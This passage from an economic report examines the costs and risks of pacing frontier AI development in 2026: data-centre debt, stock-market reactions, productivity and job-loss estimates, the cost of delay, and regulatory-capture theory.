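A hyperscaler that rents a data centre for 15 years takes on an obligation much like a debt, but its accounts may not show it until the lease begins. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion do not appear on their balance sheets.

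Meta's Hyperion data centre, one of the largest ever planned, is an example of these arrangements. It will cost about $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, about 90% of the cost.

Meta will be the only tenant, with five successive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049. It can leave at the end of any lease, but if it does, the owners sell the part it leaves, and Meta must make up the difference if the price falls below a guaranteed minimum. The joint venture pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The extra interest comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Meta accepts this cost to keep the debt off its books, because having it there might have hurt the company's credit rating and share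 price.

Economists at the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks) call such deals "shadow borrowing".

All of this depends on customers' promises to buy computing power, and a few AI developers account for a large part of the demand. When Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating, and neither could have supported borrowing on this scale alone. They rented computers from hyperscalers, and lenders trusted the hyperscalers to pay.

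### Who loses if a data centre earns less than planned

If sales of AI services disappointed, the losses would probably move through the chain in this order:

1. AI developers earn less and buy less computing power, or ask to renegotiate what they have promised to buy.
2. Hyperscalers are left with spare computers. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that they might move work out of rented data centres and into those they own.
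3. The owners of the rented buildings lose income once the leases run out, and the value of their buildings falls.
4. Lenders lose money if a building becomes worth less than the debt on it.

Debt on data centre buildings and their power supply is often 70 to 80% of their value. For example, a data centre worth $100 million might have $75 million of debt and no guarantee from the tenant. If its value falls by 20%, the owners lose $20 million of their $25 million and the lenders lose nothing. If it falls by 40%, the owners lose all $25 million and the lenders lose $15 million, a fifth of what they lent.

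Hyperion's owners have much less equity to absorb a fall in value. A 20% fall would make the project worth $24 billion. If the joint venture still owed the full $27 billion, the owners would lose their $3 billion and the lenders would be $3 billion short. Meta's guarantee would cover at least part of that shortfall, so its shareholders would bear the loss, and the lenders would suffer mainly if Meta itself got into serious trouble. The first lease runs until 2033, so a slowdown in 2027 would not immediately let Meta leave.

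Ordinary savers may ultimately bear the losses. According to Chicago Booth, a developer may borrow from private-credit funds, insurers, pension funds and funds aimed at individual investors. Some of these savers would lose on their AI shares at the same time. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the shares of data-centre property companies, which used to move about half as much as the wider stock market, now move about one for one with it.

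Central bankers disagree somewhat about how dangerous a fall in AI share prices would be. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in January that the risks to the economy and the financial system appeared moderate. They also noted that share prices had risen far ahead of prices in debt markets, so shareholders were much more optimistic than lenders. By late November the Bank of England thought the scale and breadth of AI borrowing was making the global financial system more vulnerable. Hyperscalers had borrowed heavily between the two assessments, which could explain why the Bank was more concerned.

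The IMF's warnings are mostly about share prices. In October 2025 it found that the American stock market depended on a few companies more than it had during the dot-com bubble, and warned of a "disorderly correction" (The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025)). Kurtenbach reports that a year later Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the fund, still listed a fall in AI shares among the risks to the world economy. But in its main forecast, the fund already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, and it still expects the US economy to grow steadily. It evidently thinks the economy can cope with slower AI spending if the slowdown is gradual.

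People worry most about the comparison with the subprime mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis. In a talk, Van Nieuwerburgh compared the $1.15 trillion of expected data-centre debt with the subprime debt of 2007, according to Markus’ Academy's *Stijin Van Nieuwerburgh on AI Data Centers* (2026). In his paper, he is more cautious and says it is premature to conclude that AI debt threatens the whole financial system as past credit booms did. In 2008 the losses fell on banks that had borrowed heavily themselves and had to find cash within days. A pension fund that loses money on a data centre doesn't face the same rush for cash, because its members can't all withdraw their savings at once. Even so, the loans pass through so many hands that it is hard to know who would lose how much. In a panic, lenders might also refuse to lend to sound companies.

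### The bust of 2000 to 2002

The dot-com bust is the closest precedent for a collapse in technology shares. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell by 78%, and the S&P 500 fell by 49%. Business investment fell in 2001 and 2002. Telecommunications companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive, and many of them went bankrupt.

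The recession that followed lasted only from March to November 2001, and output fell by less than 1%. Consumers kept spending through it. The Fed cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and Congress cut taxes. House prices were also rising, so many families felt richer even as their shares fell.

The bust hurt workers much more than the small fall in GDP suggests. Unemployment kept rising for a year and a half after the recession ended and peaked at 6.3% in June 2003. The number of jobs did not return to its earlier level until early 2005.

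Some conditions are better now. The hyperscalers are among the most profitable companies in the world, whereas many of the telecommunications companies had weak earnings and paid high interest rates. AI services also already have paying customers. OpenAI's revenue in November 2026 was running at about $50 billion a year, although it had barely grown in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

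Other differences make the AI boom more dangerous:

- It is bigger. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that investment in telecommunications and fibre averaged 0.8% of GDP a year from 1996 to 2003, and projects about 2.8% for the AI build-out from 2025 to 2032. That would exceed even railway construction after the Civil War, at 2.4%.
- The equipment wears out or becomes obsolete faster. Fibre-optic cable stayed useful for decades, so later companies could buy it cheaply and build on it. AI chips may lose most of their value within several years.
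- The Fed has less room to help. Its rate is below 4%, compared with 6.5% in 2000, and inflation is above its target. A crash would reduce inflation, but the Fed might wait for evidence of that before cutting rates sharply.
- House prices are less likely to come to the rescue, because the housing market is already weak.

Investors' thinking also resembles that of 1999. *'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management. Since 1985, analysts have on average predicted that the earnings of S&P 500 companies would grow by about 13% a year, but actual growth has been about 7%. Lamont argues that strong profits lead people to expect too much, and that shareholders will be disappointed over the next five years as they were after 2000. He published this in June, three months before Amodei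 called for a slowdown.

### How AI shares moved in autumn 2026

Amodei's first essay appeared on a Saturday, so investors could first respond on Monday, 14 September. The S&P 500 fell 0.48% that day and the Nasdaq Composite 0.56%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Chipmakers fell further. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD lost 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

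But shares in several of the companies that buy the chips rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Alphabet was up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down 1.6%. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown might suit these companies because, if AI stopped improving so fast, they could stop building data centres and earn money from the ones they have. Amazon did something similar with its warehouses after the pandemic, and its cash flow surged.

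If Luria is right, a slowdown would move some wealth from chipmakers' shareholders to hyperscalers' shareholders, so total household wealth would fall by less than readers of headlines about Nvidia would expect.

Share prices reflect both how likely a slowdown is and how much damage it would do, so the small fall in the index doesn't prove that a slowdown would do little harm. Investors had good reason to doubt that one would happen. President Trump had rejected the idea on Sunday, and Luria pointed out that no company had announced a halt to training. If the essay had raised the chance of a severe slowdown by 5 percentage points, and such a slowdown would halve the value of chipmakers, their shares should have fallen by 0.05 × 50%, or 2.5%. A one-in-four chance of a mild slowdown that lowered their value by 10% would have had the same effect, so one day's prices don't show which kind of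 slowdown investors had priced in.

There was also other bad news that Monday. Oil was above $105 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds touched 5%, and investors expected the Fed to raise rates two days later. The Nasdaq closed at a record high on 6 October, so any effect the essay had on the market as a whole did not last long.

Shares then began a much longer fall. On 5 November, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Nasdaq dropped 5.4% by the afternoon and the S&P 500 dropped 4%. *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026) attributes this to bets that Democrats would slow the building of data centres. The pattern of losses largely supports this explanation.

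An index of chip companies fell nearly 10%, and shares in companies that rent out AI computers, such as CoreWeave, fell between 13% and 17%, while Amazon's shares fell 1.7% and Alphabet's 1%.

The timing fits less well with the idea that fear of the new Congress caused Thursday's fall. The Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest companies, was already more than 10% below its peak on the Monday before the vote. The Dow Jones index rose by more than 1,500 points on the Wednesday after the vote, so investors would have had to react a day late to what the result meant for data centres.

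On 20 November the S&P 500 lost another 3.7% in one day (Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026)). That left it more than 10% below its record, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*. ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026) lists several causes:

- Investors worried that AI would be less profitable than promised.
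- AI companies were borrowing more just as interest rates seemed likely to rise.
- Newly elected Democrats promised to crack down on the industry, and the incoming governors of Texas and Georgia had vowed to stop new data-centre construction.
- Jensen Huang suddenly left his post as chief executive of Nvidia.

Only the third cause involves policy, and it concerns buildings rather than limits on AI models. Nobody can say how much of the fall each cause explains, because the causes overlapped for weeks.

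Amodei's second essay, in which he called for a law that could block training runs, offers another small test. On 1 December, the day after he published it, the Nasdaq rose 1.3% and Nvidia rose 2.7%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Investors may have thought such a law unlikely, or they may have cared more about that day's business news, which included a partnership between Nvidia and the chip company Cerebras.

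On 4 December AI shares fell again after reports about OpenAI's weak revenue and a late financial filing by Nvidia. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297, about 4% lower than on 14 September, and the Nasdaq was almost 8% lower. An employment report that day showed that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, although unemployment fell to 4%. An economist at ING Bank named construction as one of the few encouraging areas. The fall in shares has not visibly reduced building work so far, but a month is too short to expect it to.

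### What a slowdown would add

The cost of a slowdown includes only losses that would not have happened anyway, and AI shares could crash without any new rule. They fell sharply in June, when a strong employment report made investors fear higher interest rates, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to shrink in 2028 in any case.

Suppose a rule were certain to cause a 25% fall in share prices, but there was a 40% chance of the same fall within a few years without it. On average, the rule would be responsible for only 60% of the damage, or about 0.5% of GDP instead of 0.9%, using the 2-cent estimate above. This assumes that a crash can happen only once. A rule that arrived during a crash might make it deeper.

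A sudden ban would be the most dangerous kind of slowdown. If a government stopped construction overnight, or took existing models off the market, developers would be left with half-built data centres that earn nothing and loans they still have to repay. Lenders would not know which borrowers were in trouble, and many investors would try to sell at once. The pause in Sanders's bill would begin immediately, but it restricts training, and it would do less harm to lenders if companies could keep selling their existing models.

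Even if a limit took effect two years after it was announced, share prices would fall on the day investors believed the announcement, because they value a company by the profits they expect in future. The delay would still give builders time to finish their current sites, companies time to renegotiate leases before they ran out, and the Fed time to cut interest rates. Fewer borrowers would default, and construction workers would have longer to find other jobs.

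Some lenders might gain from a gradual limit. One of the main risks of a data-centre loan is that better chips and designs make the building obsolete before the borrower has repaid the debt. If AI progress slowed, existing equipment might stay competitive for longer. Van Nieuwerburgh also notes that a shortage of new capacity could raise the value of existing data centres by limiting competition. A limit on new construction could have the same effect, as long as people kept buying AI services. The owners of unfinished data centres could lose money.

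## Growth and jobs lost or saved by slower AI progress

The damage to construction and share prices would mostly come in the first few years of a slowdown. Slower progress could do more damage in the long run through the supply effect, the change in what the economy can produce. If better AI makes workers more productive, people go without the extra output until it arrives.

### How much AI might add to output

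Most estimates start from one multiplication:

gain in productivity = share of work that AI affects × average saving on that work

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and cut their cost by about 14%. This gives a 0.66% gain over the whole decade in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the bank Goldman Sachs were far more optimistic in 2023. They thought AI could automate about a quarter of American work tasks and, once most companies used it, would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade.

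Acemoglu's figure is lower largely because he counted only the tasks that companies could profitably hand over to AI within ten years. He also left out gains from better science. A critic in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) replied that the result is misleading if many of those gains arrive in years 10 to 15.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions. Some worked alone and the rest had one of 13 AI models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by 8%. Using that rate in Acemoglu's framework, he projects that US productivity will rise by about 20% over a decade if models keep improving and remain cheap to run.

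Anthropic got a similar figure for existing models. Its researchers estimated that these could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth if businesses fully adopted them within ten years, according to TIME, which compounds to about 20% over the decade. The estimate is probably too high, because the researchers estimated time savings from people's conversations with Claude, and savings in field trials are about a quarter as large. Anthropic (2026) later lowered the estimate by accounting for tasks at which Claude fails.

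The most detailed recent work also comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in people believing AI will be important. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy under three sets of assumptions about 2030. Without AI, GDP grows by 2% a year and unemployment is 3.8%.

| Scenario for 2030 | Work AI can affect | Share of that work done with AI | Productivity on those tasks | GDP compared with no AI | GDP growth that year | Unemployment |
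|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | +35% | +1.6% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | +57% | +8.3% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | more than doubles | +32.4% | 15.4% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate and the substantial one to Goldman Sachs's. Korinek and his co-authors give no probabilities for the scenarios. They also surveyed nearly 11,000 American adults, whose median answers imply a GDP gain of 8.6%. Fortune (2026) reports that some economists, including Ben Moll, doubt that growth will reach the rates in the higher scenarios.

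Low estimates of growth from AI generally assume AI like recent models and slow adoption, while high estimates, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains, assume AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work and improve itself. Even if AI automated research, growth might not become explosive, because the tasks AI could not speed up would hold back the rest. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several economic models of such bottlenecks, including one in which growth still becomes explosive if automation advances fast enough.

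### What a year of delay would cost

Suppose that AI will eventually raise output by a fixed percentage, and that a slowdown moves the whole path back by some number of years without changing where it ends. The total loss, without discounting, is then simple:

loss = eventual gain as a share of GDP × years of delay

It makes no difference whether the gain arrives suddenly or gradually, because the economy reaches each stage the same number of years late. With GDP at $33 trillion and the three gains from the table, the losses are:

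| Length of delay | AI adds 1.6% | AI adds 8.3% | AI adds 32.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $20 billion | $105 billion | $410 billion |
| 75 days | $110 billion | $560 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| 1 year | $530 billion | $2.7 trillion | $10.7 trillion |
| 10 years | $5.3 trillion | $27 trillion | $107 trillion |

Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period, and 75 days is the middle of the range Amodei wants in law. He would apply the wait to each significantly more capable model, so the delays could add up. Six 75-day waits would total about 1.2 years, or $3.4 trillion in the middle column. The actual delay would be shorter if researchers made progress by other means while they waited.

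The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence by roughly ten years, until 2040, partly by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare. If superintelligence would otherwise have brought the extreme scenario around 2030, the delay would cost roughly the last figure in the table, more than three years of GDP.

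The loss compounds if AI raises the growth rate itself. Suppose that growth without AI is 2% a year and that AI raises it permanently. After a delay, the economy grows just as fast as it would have done, but from a lower base, so it never catches up. The next table gives the permanent shortfall in output:

| Growth with AI | After a delay of 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
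| 5% | 2.9% | 5.6% | 13.5% |
| 15% | 11.3% | 21.3% | 45.1% |

With 3% annual growth, a one-year delay costs about $330 billion in the first year and nearly $780 billion in the thirtieth, for a total of about $16 trillion over 30 years. Discounting would shrink this total considerably, because much of the loss is far in the future.

The first calculation probably fits the years up to 2030 better. Korinek and colleagues find that by then AI has raised the stock of new ideas by only 0.6%, even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways AI could speed up its own development. Amodei wants to slow that process because he thinks it is dangerous, so delay may reduce growth most in the circumstances where it is most useful.

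The loss also depends on what would have happened without the rule. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed a letter in favour of pacing, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). That would be a loss only compared with the even faster progress he expects otherwise, not compared with the progress of recent years. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, goes further and argues that smoother progress ends up faster. This could be true if, for example, pacing prevented an accident that would have led to a much longer ban.

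### Better models or wider use of existing ones

Those estimates of the losses are too high for most of the proposed measures, because they are based on a slowdown that delays every benefit of AI. During a slowdown, customers could still find uses for existing models, and engineers could still make them cheaper to run. Anton Korinek told NPR that AI will have no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it" (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026)).

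The Anthropic scenarios make it possible to estimate how much of the gain needs better models. In mid-2026, by their measures, AI could affect about 14% of work, and people used it for about a tenth of that. Suppose that models stopped improving at that point but adoption continued as each scenario assumes. Multiplying the share of work, the rate of use, the gain per task (as a logarithm) and labour's 60% share of income gives these rough gains in total factor productivity by 2030:

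| Scenario | If models keep improving | If models stay as in mid-2026 | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.7% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Substantial | 3.2% | 1.2% | 36% |
| Extreme | 14.4% | 2.3% | 16% |

The first column is close to the full model's results, so the shortcut seems reasonable. In the substantial scenario, about a third of the gain would arrive even if nobody trained a better model, so a one-year halt in model improvement would cost about $1.7 trillion instead of $2.7 trillion. If people eventually used the mid-2026 models for all the work those models can affect, the gain would reach 2.9%, almost as much as the gain in the substantial scenario for 2030, but getting there might take many more years.

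This estimate has two errors in opposite directions. The 14% comes from how people used Claude in late 2025 and counts rare uses as zero, so existing models can probably do more than that. But better models attract new users, so adoption would probably be slower if models stopped improving.

Merali's experiment also suggests that having any AI matters more than having the newest. Participants with AI earned 81% more per minute in basic pay than those without it, whereas each year of model progress cut the time per task by only 8%. He attributes 44% of that progress to better methods and the rest to more computation. If the same split held under a cap on training computation, the time per task would still fall by about 3.5% a year. Better models also did not improve the quality of what people produced with AI, apparently because people stopped once their work was good enough. The participants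 used simple chatbots, however, and gained much less on tasks that needed several steps and outside tools. Newer models may do far better on such tasks, so a delay could reduce growth by more than the experiment implies.

Ravi Kumar, chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant, argued against the slowdown in TIME on 28 September (Kumar (2026), *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*). In June he told Fortune that there had been "a little bit of fearmongering" about a jobs collapse, and that he expected AI to create more jobs. Cognizant hired 20,000 graduates into entry-level jobs in 2025.

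Cognizant's analysis, however, makes a pause at the frontier look less costly. The company estimated in July that businesses were failing to realise $4.5 trillion of the value AI could already deliver, and said the gap "is not a compute problem" but one of people and processes. Kumar wrote in December 2025 that what mattered now was "conversion speed", meaning how quickly companies turn AI capacity into results. If he is right, many businesses could use a pause to catch up with the models they already have.

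Cognizant makes money by helping them do so. In November it announced a group of more than 25,000 people to work with Claude, and a service that runs clients' Claude systems (EconoTimes, *Cognizant Forms Claude Frontier Capability Group of More Than 25,000*). Kumar has called AI agents the biggest opportunity in business computing since digitisation (Gandharv (2026), *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*). It isn't clear whether his commercial interest favours faster or slower AI progress. New models give his clients a reason to buy more help, but models that change less often might be easier for his staff to install.

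Countries that do not build frontier models have a similar reason to care more about adoption. Analysts told CNA that wider use of AI, and dealing with its consequences, was a more immediate concern for India than developing frontier models (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026).

### What has happened to jobs

AI has not yet visibly raised overall unemployment in the United States. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment has not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. He does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027. Anthropic's chief executive had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's head of economics just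 explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

Young people may be having a harder time finding work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 had fallen more in exposed occupations, although it could not detect a fall in total employment. But Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects, which suggests another cause in Canada, such as a weak economy.

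These findings are compatible with McCrory's. People interviewed in one Anthropic study described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A company that stops recruiting juniors does not directly make anyone unemployed, and graduates who take a different job or stay in education do not count as unemployed.

Slowing AI now would save few existing jobs, but it could postpone larger losses if AI turns out to be very capable. Compared with no AI, a labour force of 170 million would have about 170,000 more people out of work in 2030 in the modest scenario, about 1.4 million more in the substantial scenario, and about 14 million more in the extreme one.

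In the extreme scenario, a delay would protect office and professional staff at some cost to other workers and a much greater cost to the owners of capital. GDP is a third higher than without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5% higher, because labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises by 81%. Office and professional staff earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, while wages in other occupations, such as construction and care, are 34% higher.

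A government could instead let AI advance and compensate the people who lose income. Korinek and his co-authors calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep office workers' total income where it would have been without AI and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. The transfer would be about as large as US spending on Social Security and Medicare combined. They add that no country has made transfers on this scale in response to new technology.

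### Automation that moves too fast

Martin Beraja of MIT and Nathan Zorzi of Dartmouth College argue in their 2022 paper *Inefficient Automation* that slowing automation can make an economy more efficient as well as fairer. The paper concerns automation in general, but the Chinese business site Huxiu presents it as the economic basis for Anthropic's interest in slowing AI (*Anthropic的AI效率失灵之忧* (2026)).

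In their model, a company can pay to automate an occupation. The displaced workers must find a different kind of work, which takes time. They may be unemployed or need retraining, and their skills may lose some value. Output doesn't rise fully until they have moved, so the costs of automation come before most of its benefits.

This is a problem for efficiency because displaced workers usually cannot borrow against their future wages. Most banks will not lend rent money to someone who expects to earn a normal salary again in three years, so the worker has to cut spending sharply at once.

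For that worker, a dollar today is worth far more than a dollar in three years. A company that can borrow at 5% values the later dollar at about 86 cents, and it uses that value to decide how fast to automate, ignoring how badly the displaced workers need money now. Across the economy, companies automate too quickly even by a standard that gives no weight to equality.

Beraja and Zorzi estimate how much this matters with a larger version of the model that includes savings, taxes and unemployment benefits:

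- If the government does nothing, automation gets halfway to its final level in about 20 years. Under the best policy it takes about 47.
- Slowing down is worth as much to people as a permanent rise of about 4% in their consumption. The figure is about 6% if the government also values redistribution.
- A single payment of $10,000 to each affected worker achieves much less, about 0.3% on the efficiency measure.
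- The best policy is slower still, at about 52 years, if unemployment or retraining lasts longer.

The benefit shrinks a lot when workers have savings or can borrow easily. Huxiu points out that the argument is therefore weaker for well-paid professionals than for call-centre staff or clerks, though AI affects both groups.

Beraja and Zorzi study a temporary tax on automation, which slows its use. Pacing would still let companies automate with existing models as fast as they like. A limit on training would help displaced workers only to the extent that future models would have displaced more workers. Kumar's proposal is closer to Beraja and Zorzi's tax than Amodei's plan is. According to TIME's *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (2026), he wants to tax the use of AI so that it supports human labour instead of eliminating it.

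### Growth against the risk of disaster

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, gives a different reason for delay. In its model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be very harmful. Society learns over time how harmful it is, and some industries cannot go back to the old technology once they have switched. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up as people learn that the technology is safe.

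Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the damage from a technology is large and grows with its productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. Suppose an industry could gain $10 billion this year by switching to AI, but there is a 10% chance that AI will cause $200 billion of damage there. The expected damage is $20 billion, so it is better to wait a year and find out whether the damage will occur. In another industry, where the possible damage is only $50 billion, the expected damage is $5 billion and it is better to switch now. If the AI were twice as powerful, and both the gain and the possible damage doubled, the net benefit of waiting in the first industry would rise from $10 billion to $20 billion.

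Unregulated companies will adopt AI too quickly if they do not bear all of the damage it causes. Applying the same rule to every industry helps but usually isn't enough, because the risks differ between industries. Like Beraja and Zorzi's, this argument is mainly about the use of AI, but it also applies to training if developers learn enough about a model's dangers during the delay.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, who also worked on the Anthropic scenarios, considers the worst case, in which AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year. Society chooses how long to use it. If every doubling of consumption adds equally to well-being, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption about 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls off somewhat faster, the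 best choice is to stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. The answer depends heavily on how much very rich people would gain from becoming richer still, which nobody can measure well.

The choice in 2026 is easier to analyse, because pacing would delay AI without giving it up. A delay is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by more than this:

break-even fall in risk = cost of the delay ÷ value of the lives at risk

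US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which puts the value of 340 million American lives at about $4,400 trillion. A one-year delay that costs $2.7 trillion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than 0.06 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600. If AI would have raised output by 32.4%, the threshold is 0.24 points for a one-year delay and 2.4 points for a ten-year delay.

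These thresholds are low, even though they leave out foreigners and future generations. They would be higher if AI saved many lives. If it would have prevented a tenth of the roughly 3 million American deaths each year, the lives lost would add about $3.9 trillion to the cost of a year's delay, and the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay would rise from 0.06 to 0.15 percentage points. Jones likewise finds that people should accept more danger from AI if it also extends their lives.

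The $13 million figure comes from data on small risks, such as the extra pay that workers demand for slightly more dangerous jobs, so it may not apply to extinction. For comparison, Jones notes in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to counter a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

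It is harder to know whether a delay lowers the risk at all. Amodei's case for pacing depends on researchers using the time well. A delay gains very little if it only postpones the same danger, and it could make things worse if it lets a less careful developer take the lead.

### If one country slows alone

Computing can move abroad quickly when a government restricts it. China had about 46% of the world's bitcoin-mining power in April 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. After a crackdown that spring, its measured share fell to zero by July. The American share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. Some Chinese mining had gone underground, however, and by early 2022 China's share was back to around a fifth.

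Data centres have moved too. When Singapore stopped approving new ones between 2019 and 2022, developers turned to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. Johor had very few data centres at the time and became one of the fastest-growing markets in the region. An American halt on construction would probably also push some projects abroad. AI data centres are slower to relocate than bitcoin machines because they need far more power and expensive buildings.

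A limit on training might move less work abroad. Developers could train models in another country, since training doesn't have to happen near customers. But Congress could remove most of the reason to leave by applying the limit to every model sold in the United States, wherever the company trained it. American export controls also limit where developers could go, because they restrict which countries can buy the best chips.

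The income at stake is smaller than the sums invested. Each $100 billion of data-centre spending that moved abroad would reduce American production by about $25 billion, because about three-quarters of such spending goes to imports, by Furman's figure. The country would also lose any sales that foreign rivals took from American developers. OpenAI's revenue is about 0.15% of US GDP, so four companies of its size would account for about 0.6%. Shareholders would lose much more. American businesses could still become more productive by using foreign models, unless the government banned them for security reasons.

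The main worry about a slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than a year, so five waiting periods of 75 days could use it up if Chinese developers kept their pace and did not need American advances to copy. But they do seem to need them to some extent. Writers in Lawfare argue that AI knowledge leaks so fast that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, and that the economic case for racing is weaker than the military one. If they are right, slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. China at first showed little sign of joining a slowdown. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that the calls for one were criticized there as a "Cold War tactic".

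## How regulation can benefit the companies it regulates

Critics of an AI slowdown worry about competition as well as growth. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports their argument that slower development at the largest companies could entrench them just as many others are trying to catch up. Economists have described several ways a company can profit from a rule that restricts it.

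### Why an industry might ask for rules

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, barriers to new companies, measures against competing products (or in favour of complementary ones), and fixed prices.

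Companies often prefer rules that benefit them to cash subsidies. When Stigler was writing, American oil refiners benefited from quotas on imported oil, which by his figures cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. The refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share it with every new company that entered the industry.

Voters tolerate such policies because each voter loses little. A $5 billion loss spread over about 200 million Americans comes to $25 each, and few people would spend an afternoon studying oil policy to save $25. The refiners had far more at stake, so lobbying was worthwhile for them.

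Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. He expected larger and more urban occupations to have obtained licensing laws earlier because they could organise more easily, but more than half of his estimates for 11 occupations were not statistically significant. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner considered the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available, but he found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. Fifty years after Stigler's article was published, an essay in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's faults.

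Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, made the theory less one-sided in a 1976 paper. In his version, regulators want support from customers as well as companies, so they give the industry only part of what it wants. Suppose a monopolist makes a product for $20 a unit and sells 40 units at $60, its most profitable price. Its profit is $1,600. If a regulator lowers the price to $55 and customers buy 45 units, the profit falls by only $25, to $1,575. Customers save $200 on the units they were already buying and gain a little from the extra five, so a politician who needs support from both groups would choose the lower price.

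Peltzman later applied this less absolute view to safety rules, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Even when rules on new drugs or banks make people safer, large companies can bear the administrative costs much more easily than small ones.

### A rule that costs rivals more

*Raising Rivals' Costs*, by Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983), analysed how a dominant company can gain by increasing its competitors' costs. This can be profitable immediately, even if the competitors stay in business, because they produce less and the dominant company can charge more. Under the older idea of predatory pricing, a company sells cheaply until its rivals go bankrupt and then raises prices, which is expensive and makes later profits uncertain. Government regulation is one way to raise rivals' costs. For instance, a compulsory product standard may exclude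 competitors while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant company can charge at its old level of output by more than it raises the company's average cost.
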